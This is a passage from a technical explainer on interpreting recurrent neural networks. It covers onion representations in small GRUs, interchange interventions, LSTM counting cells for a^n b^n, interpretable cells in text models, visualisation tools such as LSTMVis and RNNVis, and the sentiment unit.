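A natural first guess is that each position has its own subspace of the state, a set of directions that no other position uses. If so, one could take the part of the state that holds the third token in one run, put it into the state from another run, and change only the third token of the output. This is called an interchange intervention. The run that receives the new values is the base, and the run that supplies them is the source. If the base is "k d m c" and the source is "b r a t", replacing the base's values for positions 1 and 3 with the source's should make the network output "b d a c".

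The difficulty is finding the subspaces, because they need not line up with single units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a network with two units that works out whether two inputs $p$ and $q$ are both 1. Its units hold

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and the answer is yes if they add up to more than 1.8. Take a base with $p=0$ and $q=1$, where the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and a source in which both inputs are 1, where they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit held $p$, copying it from the source into the base should turn the answer into yes. But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the answer stays no. Rotating the state by 20 degrees gives coordinates that are exactly $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first of these and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, and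 the answer becomes yes. The method of Geiger and colleagues, distributed alignment search, finds such a rotation by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Csordás and colleagues also had to learn which rotated coordinates belong to which position. For position $k$, the edited state is

$$\hat{h} = R^\top\big(m_k \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1 - m_k) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

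where $R$ is the rotation and $m_k$ contains a 1 for every coordinate assigned to position $k$ and a 0 for the rest. Each coordinate can belong to at most one position, and some can remain unassigned, which leaves room for other information such as the length of the sequence. A swap counts as a success only if the whole output is right.

The swaps always worked in networks with 1,024 units and worked 91% of the time in those with 512, so these larger networks have a separate subspace for each position. In networks with 64 units, the swaps almost never worked.

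The next guess was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because after "d" it could find the pair that begins with "d" and output the other half. Pairs alone cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks also handle sequences such as "d a d c", where two pairs begin with "d". The test is the same as before, except that changing one token now means replacing both pairs that contain it. Pair swaps worked 97% of the time with 256 units and 54% with 128, but only 1% with 64. The high scores for 512 and 1,024 units don't show whether those networks store pairs, since a network with a subspace for each position passes this test automatically.

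A failed search is weak evidence that the subspaces don't exist, so Csordás and colleagues checked the method on other networks, which they trained without feeding outputs back in during the repeat phase. Pair swaps worked 95% of the time in those with 64 units, so the search can find subspaces in a state of this size when they exist.

### Gates that close together

The small networks did the task, but neither guess explained how. Csordás and colleagues then plotted the update gates as a heat map. In the GRU equations given earlier, an open gate overwrites a unit's old value.

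In the network with 1,024 units, the gates close sharply and at different times. Once its gate has closed, a unit keeps what it last received, so the units whose gates close right after the third token hold the third token. The pattern was the same for every input sequence. In the network with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together.

The GRU update shows what gradual closing would do. Suppose all units share one gate value $z_t$ at each step, and ignore the fact that each new candidate also depends on the old state. The candidate written at token $t$ then enters the final state with weight

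$$w_t = z_t \prod_{s=t+1}^{L} (1 - z_s)$$

With gate values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 for three tokens, the weights are 0.80, 0.099 and 0.01, so each token is stored at roughly a tenth of the size of the one before. Falling gates therefore give the largest weight to the earliest token, which the network has to output first. A constant gate of 0.5 would instead give the largest weight to the newest token. If the gate stays at 1 through the third token and then drops to 0, only the third token remains, as in the large network.

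This suggested that small networks store a token's position as a size. The heat map could not confirm or rule this out, because a gate value shows how much of a unit changes, not what the new value represents.

### Peeling a state by hand

Suppose there are two symbols, a = (1,0) and b = (0,1), and that the network stores the first token at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence a, b, a becomes

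$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

Decoding starts with the larger coordinate, which is the first, so the first token is a. Subtracting a at scale 1 leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second coordinate is now larger, so the next token is b. Subtracting b at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), so the last token is a. Csordás and colleagues call such states onion representations because decoding removes one layer at a time. Autoregressive decoding matters because the network needs the token it has just output in order to subtract that token's layer.

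The first coordinate, 1.01, is the sum of the a at position 1 and the a at position 3. A person can separate them by reading the decimal digits, but a linear probe can't, because it only computes a weighted sum of the coordinates. The two coordinates in this example always add up to 1.11, so the second gives the probe no information beyond the first. In descending order of the first coordinate, the eight possible sequences are aaa, aab, aba, abb, baa, bab, bba and bbb. A cut-off in the middle recovers the first token for all eight. The third token alternates between a and b down the list, as the oldest input did in the single tanh unit of the previous section, and the best cut-off gets it right for five of the eight sequences.

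The scales can be closer together than this. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network in which each token is stored at 0.4 times the size of the one before, and all five copies they trained solved the task perfectly. Any factor below one half works, because all the later tokens together are then smaller than the current one.

### Changing one layer

If the small GRUs work in this way, it should be possible to change a token by adding the right difference at the right size. In the example, turning the middle b into an a means adding 0.1 × (1,−1), which gives (1.11, 0), the code for a, a, a. For the real networks, the edit at position $j$ was

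$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

with one learned vector $e$ for each symbol and four learned vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ that set the scale for each unit. The main part is the exponential term. In networks with 64 units the edit produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which rules out a learned decay, accuracy fell to 21%.

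| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Swap by position | Swap by pair | Edit by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is a problem for the onion account, since the edit works just as well in large networks that have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suspect this is because every unit has its own decay rate in the edit, so a mixture of fast and slow rates can imitate units that close at different times. That seems right, but it means a successful edit alone cannot show that a network stores order by size. The case for the small networks also depends on the failed swaps and the gates that close together. The separate decay rates also let a token's direction change somewhat from one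 position to the next, so the edit tests something looser than the fixed directions of the worked example.

Only small networks rely on this code, probably because they lack space. To give each of 30 symbols a different direction at each of 9 positions, a network needs 270 directions, which would overlap heavily in 64 dimensions, while an onion needs only 30, one for each symbol.

### What the probes could read

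Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks. A linear probe scored 1%, and a probe with a nonlinear layer scored 4%. A new GRU started from the same state scored 25% without seeing its own outputs and 98% when it saw them. A probe designed to remove one token at a time scored 97%. The scores evidently count whole sequences, since guessing would get about 3% of single symbols right. A linear probe could therefore read the first few tokens quite well and still score close to zero.

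The network can repeat all the tokens, so its state must contain them, and a failed linear probe therefore does not show that information is absent. The nonlinear probe's failure is more surprising, because people often use such probes to check whether information is present in any form. This one had to output all positions at once and did not learn to peel. The linear probe scored 89% on networks with the same task and number of units that differed only in never receiving their own outputs.

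A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on games of Othello, in which linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that are often conflated under the word "linear". Features are linearly represented if the state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature present. They are linearly accessible if a weighted sum of units recovers each one. The state (1.01, 0.1) is linearly represented, with "a at position 1" as the vector (1,0) and "a at position 3" as (0.01,0), but its third token is not linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ features out of a large number are present at once,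 the number of units needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$ with an unrestricted decoder, but nearly as $k^2$ with a linear one. These bounds are consistent with the table, but they leave out constant factors, so they do not predict the size at which a GRU should switch codes.

### Beyond nine random tokens

An onion representation suits recall in a fixed order, forwards or backwards. It cannot give direct access to the sixth token, because the first five must be removed first. Csordás and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the simplicity of the task and the fact that only small GRUs depended on the code. They suspect that LSTMs, transformers and other models could learn something similar when space is limited, but did not test this.

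Numerical precision is another limit. If each token is stored at 0.4 times the size of the one before it, the ninth has a size of about 0.0007, but the 16-bit format used in the experiments can only represent values about 0.008 apart in the range from 1 to 2. The GRUs still learned the code easily in this format, perhaps because many units store the same information.

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the code in a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words, given as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). They measured how much each phoneme changed the combined hidden and cell state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank along the word, as in an onion. But its direction also varied with position. For the same phoneme, the directions were similar at neighbouring positions and almost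 perpendicular at distant ones. They call this pattern a spiral, and it resembles the shrinking and turning arrows of the linear delay networks.

They then edited the state to replace one phoneme. The onion edit worked 63% of the time when the result was a made-up word and 90% when it was a real word. Adding rotation raised these figures to 72% and 93%. Swapping a separate subspace for each position worked 0% and 10% of the time. Rotation helped most from the fourth phoneme onwards, where the sizes are too small to tell positions apart easily. These results come from a single trained network. Momeni and colleagues also found that responses in human auditory cortex change less with each successive phoneme of a word, but they could not test for rotation with their recordings.

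A more general description of such codes comes from work on tensor product representations, which give each item a vector $f_i$ and each position a vector $r_i$. The state is a linear function of

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

where ⊗ here multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover each item exactly. In the worked example the position vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which cannot be independent, and so the operation does not exist.

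In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted this formula to networks with 256 units that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. When they replaced the final state with the formula's output, the networks produced the right answer 99.97% of the time on average. Linear probes did worse on the GRUs and LSTMs. In a GRU that reversed sequences, the probe for the last token, which the network outputs first, was always right, while the probe for the first token was right only 59% of the time. An onion representation would produce this pattern, though Zhang and McCoy did not test for one. The LSTM that copied sequences does not fit the pattern at the last position.

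Networks of the same kind can also learn different codes for the same task. *Brain-like slot representation for sequence working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that networks trained to recall items in order fell into two types. One type kept each item in its own subspace and could handle sequence lengths not used in training. The other moved items between subspaces over time and failed on new lengths. Csordás and colleagues tested their GRUs only on lengths that occurred in training, so it is unknown whether an onion code would work on longer sequences.

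### Are features directions?

Order is a problem for the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis even without onion representations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that if a state is the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same state. Using unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would distinguish them, but doing this for every word would require an enormous number of vectors. McCoy and colleagues found that tensor products approximate the states of recurrent networks and of seven large language models well, including for combinations of word and position left out when fitting the formula.

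The strong version now has few defenders. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of it "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Lee and colleagues list other exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, and conclude that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The GRUs support this, since whether the representation is linear changes between 64 and 512 units.

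Giving up linearity altogether would not help. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if interchange interventions may use any invertible map instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, their maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A nonlinear account of a state is therefore worth testing only if it could fail. The onion edit could have failed, because it had to describe every change of token at every position with 30 symbol vectors and one formula for size.

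## Cells that count letters and track quotes

For some tasks, an activation trace comes close to explaining the whole network. One such task is recognising the set of strings written $a^n b^n$, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's, as in aaabbb. A network can solve this task by counting, but not by memorising strings, because $n$ has no upper limit. In 2001, Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* that LSTMs learn this set and also $a^n b^n c^n$, which to their knowledge no recurrent network had learned before.

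Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained LSTMs with ten cells on both sets and plotted every cell against time. In the network for $a^n b^n$, the plot shows a cell that moves by a roughly constant step at each a and back by a similar step at each b.

### A counter made from gates

An LSTM cell updates by $c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$. Weiss and colleagues give values of the forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the candidate $g_t$ that turn this into a counter:

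| Operation | $f_t$ | $i_t$ | $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count up | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Count down | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Keep the count | 1 | 0 | any |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 0 | any |

If a cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, its value goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on the string aaabbb. With the output gate open, the readout receives $\tanh(c_t)$, which is zero only when the count is zero, so a zero at the end of the string means it has as many a's as b's. The counter alone is not enough, because abab also ends at zero. The network must also store whether a b has appeared, so that it can reject any later a. If another cell stores this, a person could use the two cells to work out the network's answer to any string.

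Two counters are enough to track the three letters in $a^n b^n c^n$. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, trained LSTMs with two cells on this language. One cell generally counted up on a and down on b, and the other counted up on b and down on c. The first cell emptied when a c arrived.

They also describe such a counter as stepping up by slightly less than it steps down. Suppose the steps are 0.99 up and 1 down. After $n$ a's and $n-1$ b's, the cell holds $1 - 0.01n$, which is positive as long as $n$ is below 100. The last b takes it to $-0.01n$. The sign therefore changes exactly when the numbers of a's and b's match, and a gate or a readout can detect a sign more easily than an exact zero. The offset also limits the counter, because with these steps the method fails once $n$ reaches 100.

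### Why a GRU does not count this way

Each new value of a GRU unit is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so the unit stays in that range. A GRU could still count in small steps, but equal steps are hard to produce. Each step is $z_t(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$, where $z_t$ is the update gate and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate, so steps shrink as the unit approaches the candidate. If the gate is fixed at 0.1 and the candidate is +1 for every a and −1 for every b, twenty a's raise the unit from zero to 0.88, but six b's bring it back to about zero. To keep the steps equal, the network would have to set its gates and candidates to precise intermediate values that depend on the current count. Weiss and colleagues argue that such values are hard to find in training and hard to maintain. The LSTM's counter only needs gates at their extremes, which large weights can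 produce.

A GRU could also represent a count by the size of a unit's value, for instance by halving it at every a. This resembles the shrinking scales in the small GRUs that repeated sequences. But the update cannot double the value, so the network would need a second unit to count the b's.

A GRU's counting is limited because its shares of the old and new values always add up to 1. An LSTM with the same constraint, $i_t = 1 - f_t$, cannot count without limit in one cell. Plain tanh networks are also bounded, but they can still count over a short range. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found that they can learn to count up and down. One of his networks had something like an explicit counter, while others held the count indirectly, in small displacements of the state's path. ReLU networks have no upper bound and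 can count with two units, one for increases and one for decreases, but they are notoriously hard to train.

### The lengths at which counting fails

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs of the same size until they made no mistakes on a separate set of strings, then tested them on longer strings.

| Network | Strings | Longest $n$ in training | First errors | Rejects correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
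| LSTM | $a^n b^n$ | 100 | above $n = 256$ | above $n = 256$ |
| GRU | $a^n b^n$ | 100 | accepts an extra b above $n = 38$ | above $n = 198$ |
| LSTM | $a^n b^n c^n$ | 50 | accepts an extra b above $n = 100$ | above $n = 120$ |
| GRU | $a^n b^n c^n$ | 50 | accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$ | above $n = 63$ |

The GRUs made errors at lengths well within their training range. Near misses such as $a^{39} b^{40}$ were rare among the incorrect strings used in training, because the letter counts were drawn independently at random. This probably explains the perfect score before the test. On 1,000 random strings that included many near misses, the LSTMs scored 100% for two letters and 98.6% for three, and the GRUs scored about 87% for both.

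The LSTM's errors are evidence that it counts. Above $n = 256$ it rejected $a^n b^n$ but accepted $a^n b^{n+1}$, as a counter would if it had drifted by about one step. Weiss and colleagues explain that the gates never quite reach their extremes, so the steps might be 0.99 up and 0.98 down. After 49 a's and 49 b's, the counter would then be at 0.49, about half a step too high. The direction of the error also rules out a simple leak, which would make the network accept strings with too few b's rather than too many. If the steps were perfect but the forget gate stood at 0.999, the counter would end at about −9 after $a^{100} b^{100}$, because the a's would have had longer to fade than the b's.

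Weiss and colleagues plotted the LSTM's state on $a^{1000} b^{1000}$. The network gets this string wrong, but its counter is still clearly visible. An error of a step or two is invisible on a vertical scale of several hundred, so the plot shows how the network counts but not whether it counts precisely enough. The GRU's traces are much harder to interpret. Some units may count within a limited range, and they become erratic around step 1,750, but the network already gives wrong answers on far shorter strings.

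Better training lets LSTMs count further before they fail. Gers and colleagues trained two-cell LSTMs on $a^n b^n c^n$ with $n$ up to 10. With ordinary gradient descent, the networks handled strings up to $n = 28$ on average and 52 at best. With a training method based on Kalman filters, which uses information from all earlier steps to estimate each weight change, the average rose to 434 in one setting. In another setting, a single network stayed correct up to $n = 10{,}000$, the longest tested. The lengths in the table therefore apply only to the particular networks that were trained. The GRU's range is bounded, though, so no training method could remove its limit at finite precision.

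### Cells in a novel and in source code

A string of a's and b's gives a network little to do except count. Karpathy, Johnson and Li, whose coloured text appeared among the plots at the start, wanted to know whether LSTMs also develop such readable cells when they learn from ordinary data. The architecture might allow these cells, but training might never produce them. They trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code (6,206,996 characters, with an alphabet of 101). They compared LSTMs, GRUs and plain tanh networks with one, two or three layers, in four sizes. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, giving them between 50,000 and 1.3 million weights.

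LSTMs and GRUs did about equally well, and both clearly beat the plain networks. This is some evidence against the argument in *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) that LSTMs do better than GRUs on language because they count better. Lines in the novel are only about 70 characters long, so a bounded counter may be enough. However, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained two-layer networks with 600 units per layer to predict the next word of newspaper text. Their LSTM reached a perplexity of 93.5, against 116.4 for the GRU and 119.9 for the plain network (lower is better), though many things other than counting could cause that gap.

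To find interpretable cells, Karpathy and colleagues coloured the text by each cell's value. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell with each character until the next newline. Others turned on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside strings and comments. Another grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened.

They remark that writing down weights for a quote cell is a simple exercise. One solution uses $q_t$, which is 1 if the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise:

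$$f_t = \sigma(10 - 20\,q_t), \qquad i_t = \sigma(-10 + 20\,q_t - 40\,h_{t-1}), \qquad g_t = o_t = 1$$

When the character is not a quotation mark, the forget gate stays almost at 1 and the input gate almost at 0, so the cell does not change. At the first quotation mark, $h_{t-1}$ is 0, so the input gate opens and the cell goes to 1. At the second, $h_{t-1}$ is about 0.76, which keeps the input gate shut while the forget gate clears the cell. The update has to depend on the cell's earlier value because the same character opens and closes a quotation.

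One quote cell stayed on for about 230 characters, which is surprising because Karpathy and colleagues sent error signals back through only 100 steps during training, so training could not directly detect any longer dependency. They suggest that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones. This can happen because the same weights apply at every step, whatever the length of the quotation. With the weights above, the cell still holds 0.99 after 230 ordinary characters. A comparison made during training also suggests that the network learns shorter dependencies first. The LSTM's predictions were initially most like those of a network that sees only the last character, and later like those of networks that see the last two, three and four.

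### How often the gates are open

Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9) on the test text. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so the researchers described the corresponding cells as nearly perfect integrators, which add up inputs without losing any.

A cut-off of 0.9 is too low to support that description. A forget gate that stays at 0.91 counts as right-saturated, yet the cell loses 85% of its contents in 20 steps. Over 230 steps, a gate at 0.99 keeps 10% of the original value and a gate at 0.999 keeps 79%. The quote cell's forget gate must have stayed closer to 1 than the cut-off requires, or other units kept renewing the cell's value. Finding out which would require looking at the gate values during a long quotation.

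No forget gate was left-saturated all the time, so no cell discarded its past state at every step. No output gate was always open or always shut, so the traces of the hidden state and the cell state can differ for any cell. In the first layer, the gates rarely came near either extreme. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models and could not explain it.

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" also found evidence in the LSTM's predictions that the network uses distant context. It compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The LSTM had the largest advantage on characters that depend on something further back, such as newlines in the novel and brackets in the code. For closing braces, its advantage grew until the matching opening brace was about 60 characters away, then slowly shrank. The LSTM's state must therefore carry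 information about line length and open braces that affects its output. But these results don't show which cells carry that information. They would be the same if the line-length cell had no effect on the predictions and the network used information stored elsewhere.

The network also failed to retain some information that a reader would remember. If it mispredicted the letters of a name such as "Mary" the first time, it almost always made the same mistakes when the name appeared again soon after. Its state tracked the structure of the text but apparently did not store a new name in a form the network could use.

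### Choosing cells by eye

Most readers first saw these cells in Karpathy's 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, which coloured text by the activity of single units in a network trained on Wikipedia. One unit was active inside web addresses. Another was active inside the double square brackets that mark links, but only from the second bracket, so Karpathy guessed that a different unit counted the brackets. A third changed almost linearly from the start of a link to its end, and he tentatively suggested that it might give the network its position within the link.

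He said that he chose these four cells because he found them interesting or interpretable. He estimated that about 5% of cells, or about 26 in a layer of 512, had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing he could interpret. The estimate is informal, and someone looking for other patterns could get a different number.

Karpathy also called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed. Each piece of information is spread across many units, and each unit helps store many pieces. The 5% of cells that are easy to interpret may therefore be a poor guide to the rest.

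Karpathy and colleagues set out to show that such cells exist, and picking cells by eye is enough to show that. It doesn't show how much the network's behaviour depends on them, or always show that a cell tracks what it seems to track. If a passage has ten sentences, some of them quotations, and each cell is on or off at random in each sentence, any one cell matches the quotations with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A network with 1,024 such cells would therefore contain one match on average by luck. Lucky matches are even more likely if the person looking would also accept a cell for questions or names. Real cells aren't random, and a cell that switches at exactly the right character, line after line, is much harder to explain as luck. Even so, the remedy is to choose the cell on one text and score it on another, counting both the quotations it misses and the times it turns on outside them.

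Karpathy and colleagues coloured the text by $\tanh(c_t)$, which also obscures changes in large cell values. It is 0.995 for a cell at 3 and 0.9999 for a cell at 5, so a counter that fell from 5 to 3 would appear not to change. Weiss and colleagues plotted the cell state itself, so their counters look like straight lines. The tanh also makes it hard for an LSTM to compare two large counts, although it can compare either one with zero. Gers and colleagues avoided this problem with peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly.

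A commenter on the blog post asked what would happen if one removed the 95% of cells that nobody could interpret. Answering that requires an ablation rather than inspection of more cells.

### Searching for more examples

LSTMVis lets users search a large body of text, which partly addresses the problem of hand-picked passages. Strobelt and colleagues first used heat maps, then replaced them with a plot that draws each unit as a line whose height shows its value. Heat maps become unreadable as the number of units grows, and they show the most important information, each unit's value, by colour, which people judge less accurately than position. They also draw attention to neighbouring rows, whose order is arbitrary. In an early version of the line plot, users had to set limits on the lines word by word, which was too cumbersome for a long phrase.

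In the later design, the user marks a phrase from step $a$ to step $b$ and sets a threshold $\ell$, and the tool selects the set of units

$$S = \{\,k : h_{t,k} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

Here $h_{t,k}$ is the value of unit $k$ at step $t$, taken from either the hidden state or the cell state. In one example, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units for the phrase "a little prince". The user can then require the units to be below the threshold at the word before the phrase and at the full stop after it. This keeps only the units that turn on for the phrase and off when it ends.

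To find matches, the tool computes the same kind of set for other stretches of text and ranks them by how many units they share with $S$. Ties go to the stretch with fewer additional units. Suppose $S$ contains units 3, 8 and 20. A stretch in which units 3, 8, 20 and 41 are on ranks above one in which only 3 and 8 are on, because it shares three units with $S$ rather than two. The tool lists the 50 best matches, and the user can colour their words by part of speech or another annotation.

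Only activations above the threshold count as on. A unit that marks a quotation by falling to −1 is therefore never selected, although it may be just as informative as one that rises to 1. A counting cell would be selected only once the count had passed the threshold.

### Parentheses, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language with parentheses up to four levels deep, in which each digit equals the current depth. The network was an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells. Most changes in the state occurred at parentheses. When they selected the text "(4", they found several units that were on at the fourth level. The same units were also on at an empty pair of parentheses at that level, where there is no digit, so they must get the depth from memory rather than from the character 4.

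The second network had 650 units in each of two layers and predicted the next word in newspaper text. Selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, even though they started with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned the beginnings of verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis" and should only supply clues for further analysis.

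They did some of that analysis themselves, outside the tool. They computed the set $S$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated text and reduced the sets to two dimensions with PCA. The two kinds of phrase fell into separate regions. This is much better evidence than two selected examples because it covers all the phrases, but it doesn't show what the units respond to. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, so units that react to articles and nouns could separate them without representing phrases at all. A fair comparison would apply the same analysis to the current words alone.

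Their third example was an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Single units in this network were quite meaningful. One turned on at the start of a common progression and stayed on until the progression resolved, even when the number of chords varied. In their text and biology networks, single units were rarely interpretable, apart from some for quotes, brackets and commas. They attribute the difference to the more regular long-term structure of the chord data. This explanation also fits the counting networks, where the task has one important quantity and a cell is available for it.

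Above about 500 units, even the line plots become hard to analyse as a whole. Strobelt and colleagues tested automatic ways to reduce the number of lines, including dimensionality reduction, but rejected them because results without a direct connection to the data were harder to interpret. Overviews such as projections of all the states also revealed little on large datasets. The tool was more immediately useful for finding faults. A researcher training a network on DNA sequences noticed that one layer used very few of its units.

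### A unit's average response to a word

Ming and colleagues objected that plotting hundreds or thousands of lines does not scale, and that a line does not explain what a unit represents. Their tool, RNNVis, describes each unit by the words that change it most. For every occurrence of a word, they take the change in the unit at that step, and then they average over all occurrences:

$$\hat{s}_k(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\, x_t = w} \big(h_{t,k} - h_{t-1,k}\big)$$

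where $N_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs. They call this the expected response of unit $k$ to $w$. For an LSTM they use the change in the cell state, since that is where long-term memory lies.

The reason for using changes is that they add up. If the state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of all the changes, so a linear readout's score for an output splits into one contribution per word:

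$$u^\top h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u^\top (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $u$ holds the readout weights for that output. The split is exact, but a word's contribution still depends on the words before it, because they determine the state that the word changes. The average is meant to reduce this dependence.

Ming and colleagues found that "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of responses across the cells of a two-layer LSTM with 600 cells per layer, while "for" produced a very different one. Nearly every word changed nearly every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to a set of words, which agrees with Karpathy's warning about distributed states. To make the pattern manageable, they grouped the units and words and displayed each group of units next to the words that affect it. The display can handle about 2,000 units in up to 20 groups.

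Averaging a cell's responses to each character works badly for the kind of cell that made this field popular. In the quote cell written out above, a quotation mark changes the cell by +1 when it opens a quotation and by −1 when it closes one. The average is zero, as it is for every other character, so the cell appears not to respond to anything. RNNVis also shows the distribution of responses to a word, where both values would appear, but a user would need a reason to look there. For the counting cell, the average responses are +1 for a and −1 for b, which accurately describe how the cell changes but don't include the count it holds.

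### Counting cells and the 2015 post in later years

Some researchers moved from studying counting cells to asking which sets of strings a network can recognise. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) extended the tests to further counting languages and to strings with two kinds of bracket. Strings with two kinds of bracket are harder because a network has to keep track of which bracket was opened last. In "([)]", the count for each kind returns to zero even though the brackets close in the wrong order. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) used such strings and an analysis of the networks' internal states to test whether LSTMs learn the rule or only statistical regularities. The difference between LSTMs and GRUs had become textbook material by 2023, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) presents it alongside the traces from Weiss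 and colleagues.

Karpathy's post is now a historical document. Thomas (2025) went back to it in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* to learn what people did before transformers.

The counters are now easy to reproduce. In cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, a small replication of the 2001 work, training two-cell LSTMs on $a^n b^n$ with $n$ up to 10 takes seconds on a laptop. All five networks handled strings up to at least $n = 65$, and three reached 100, the longest tested. In the network plotted, one cell's value rises and then falls linearly, while the other's falls and then rises. On $a^n b^n c^n$, five three-cell networks reached only $n = 18$ to 29, and the traces are messier, with each letter changing a different combination of cells. Weiss and colleagues had found two clean counters for the same strings. The replication does not show whether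 rotating the state would reveal two counters in its network too, or whether the count is spread across the cells in a less readable way.

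## Testing single units for sentiment and grammatical number

The traces of the quote and line-length cells showed that a unit's value can follow a property of the text, but not that the network relies on the unit. Two well-known findings about LSTM language models are based on interventions as well as traces. One is about a unit that follows the sentiment of a review, and the other is about units that store whether a subject is singular or plural.

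### A unit that follows sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. In this variant of the LSTM, the current input also changes how the old state feeds into the new one. Training took a month on four graphics processors. The network received no labels indicating whether a review was favourable.

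They then used the network's state to classify other texts. They ran the network over each text, took tanh of the final cell state and trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 values. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8%, against an earlier best of 90.2%. Its training minimised the error plus an L1 penalty:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|$$

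Here $w_k$ is the classifier's weight on unit $k$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes weights that help little to exactly zero. The classifier used few units, and one of them predicted sentiment almost on its own. On full-length film reviews from the website IMDB, this unit's final values formed two clear clusters, and a single cut-off classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised this to 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains.

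A unit can hold sentiment information even if adding it to another unit doesn't improve the classifier. If unit A holds the sentiment $s$ and unit B holds $0.5s$, B has all the same information as A, so adding it improves nothing. The L1 penalty would also make the classifier use A and ignore B, because getting $s$ takes a weight of 1 from A and 2 from B.

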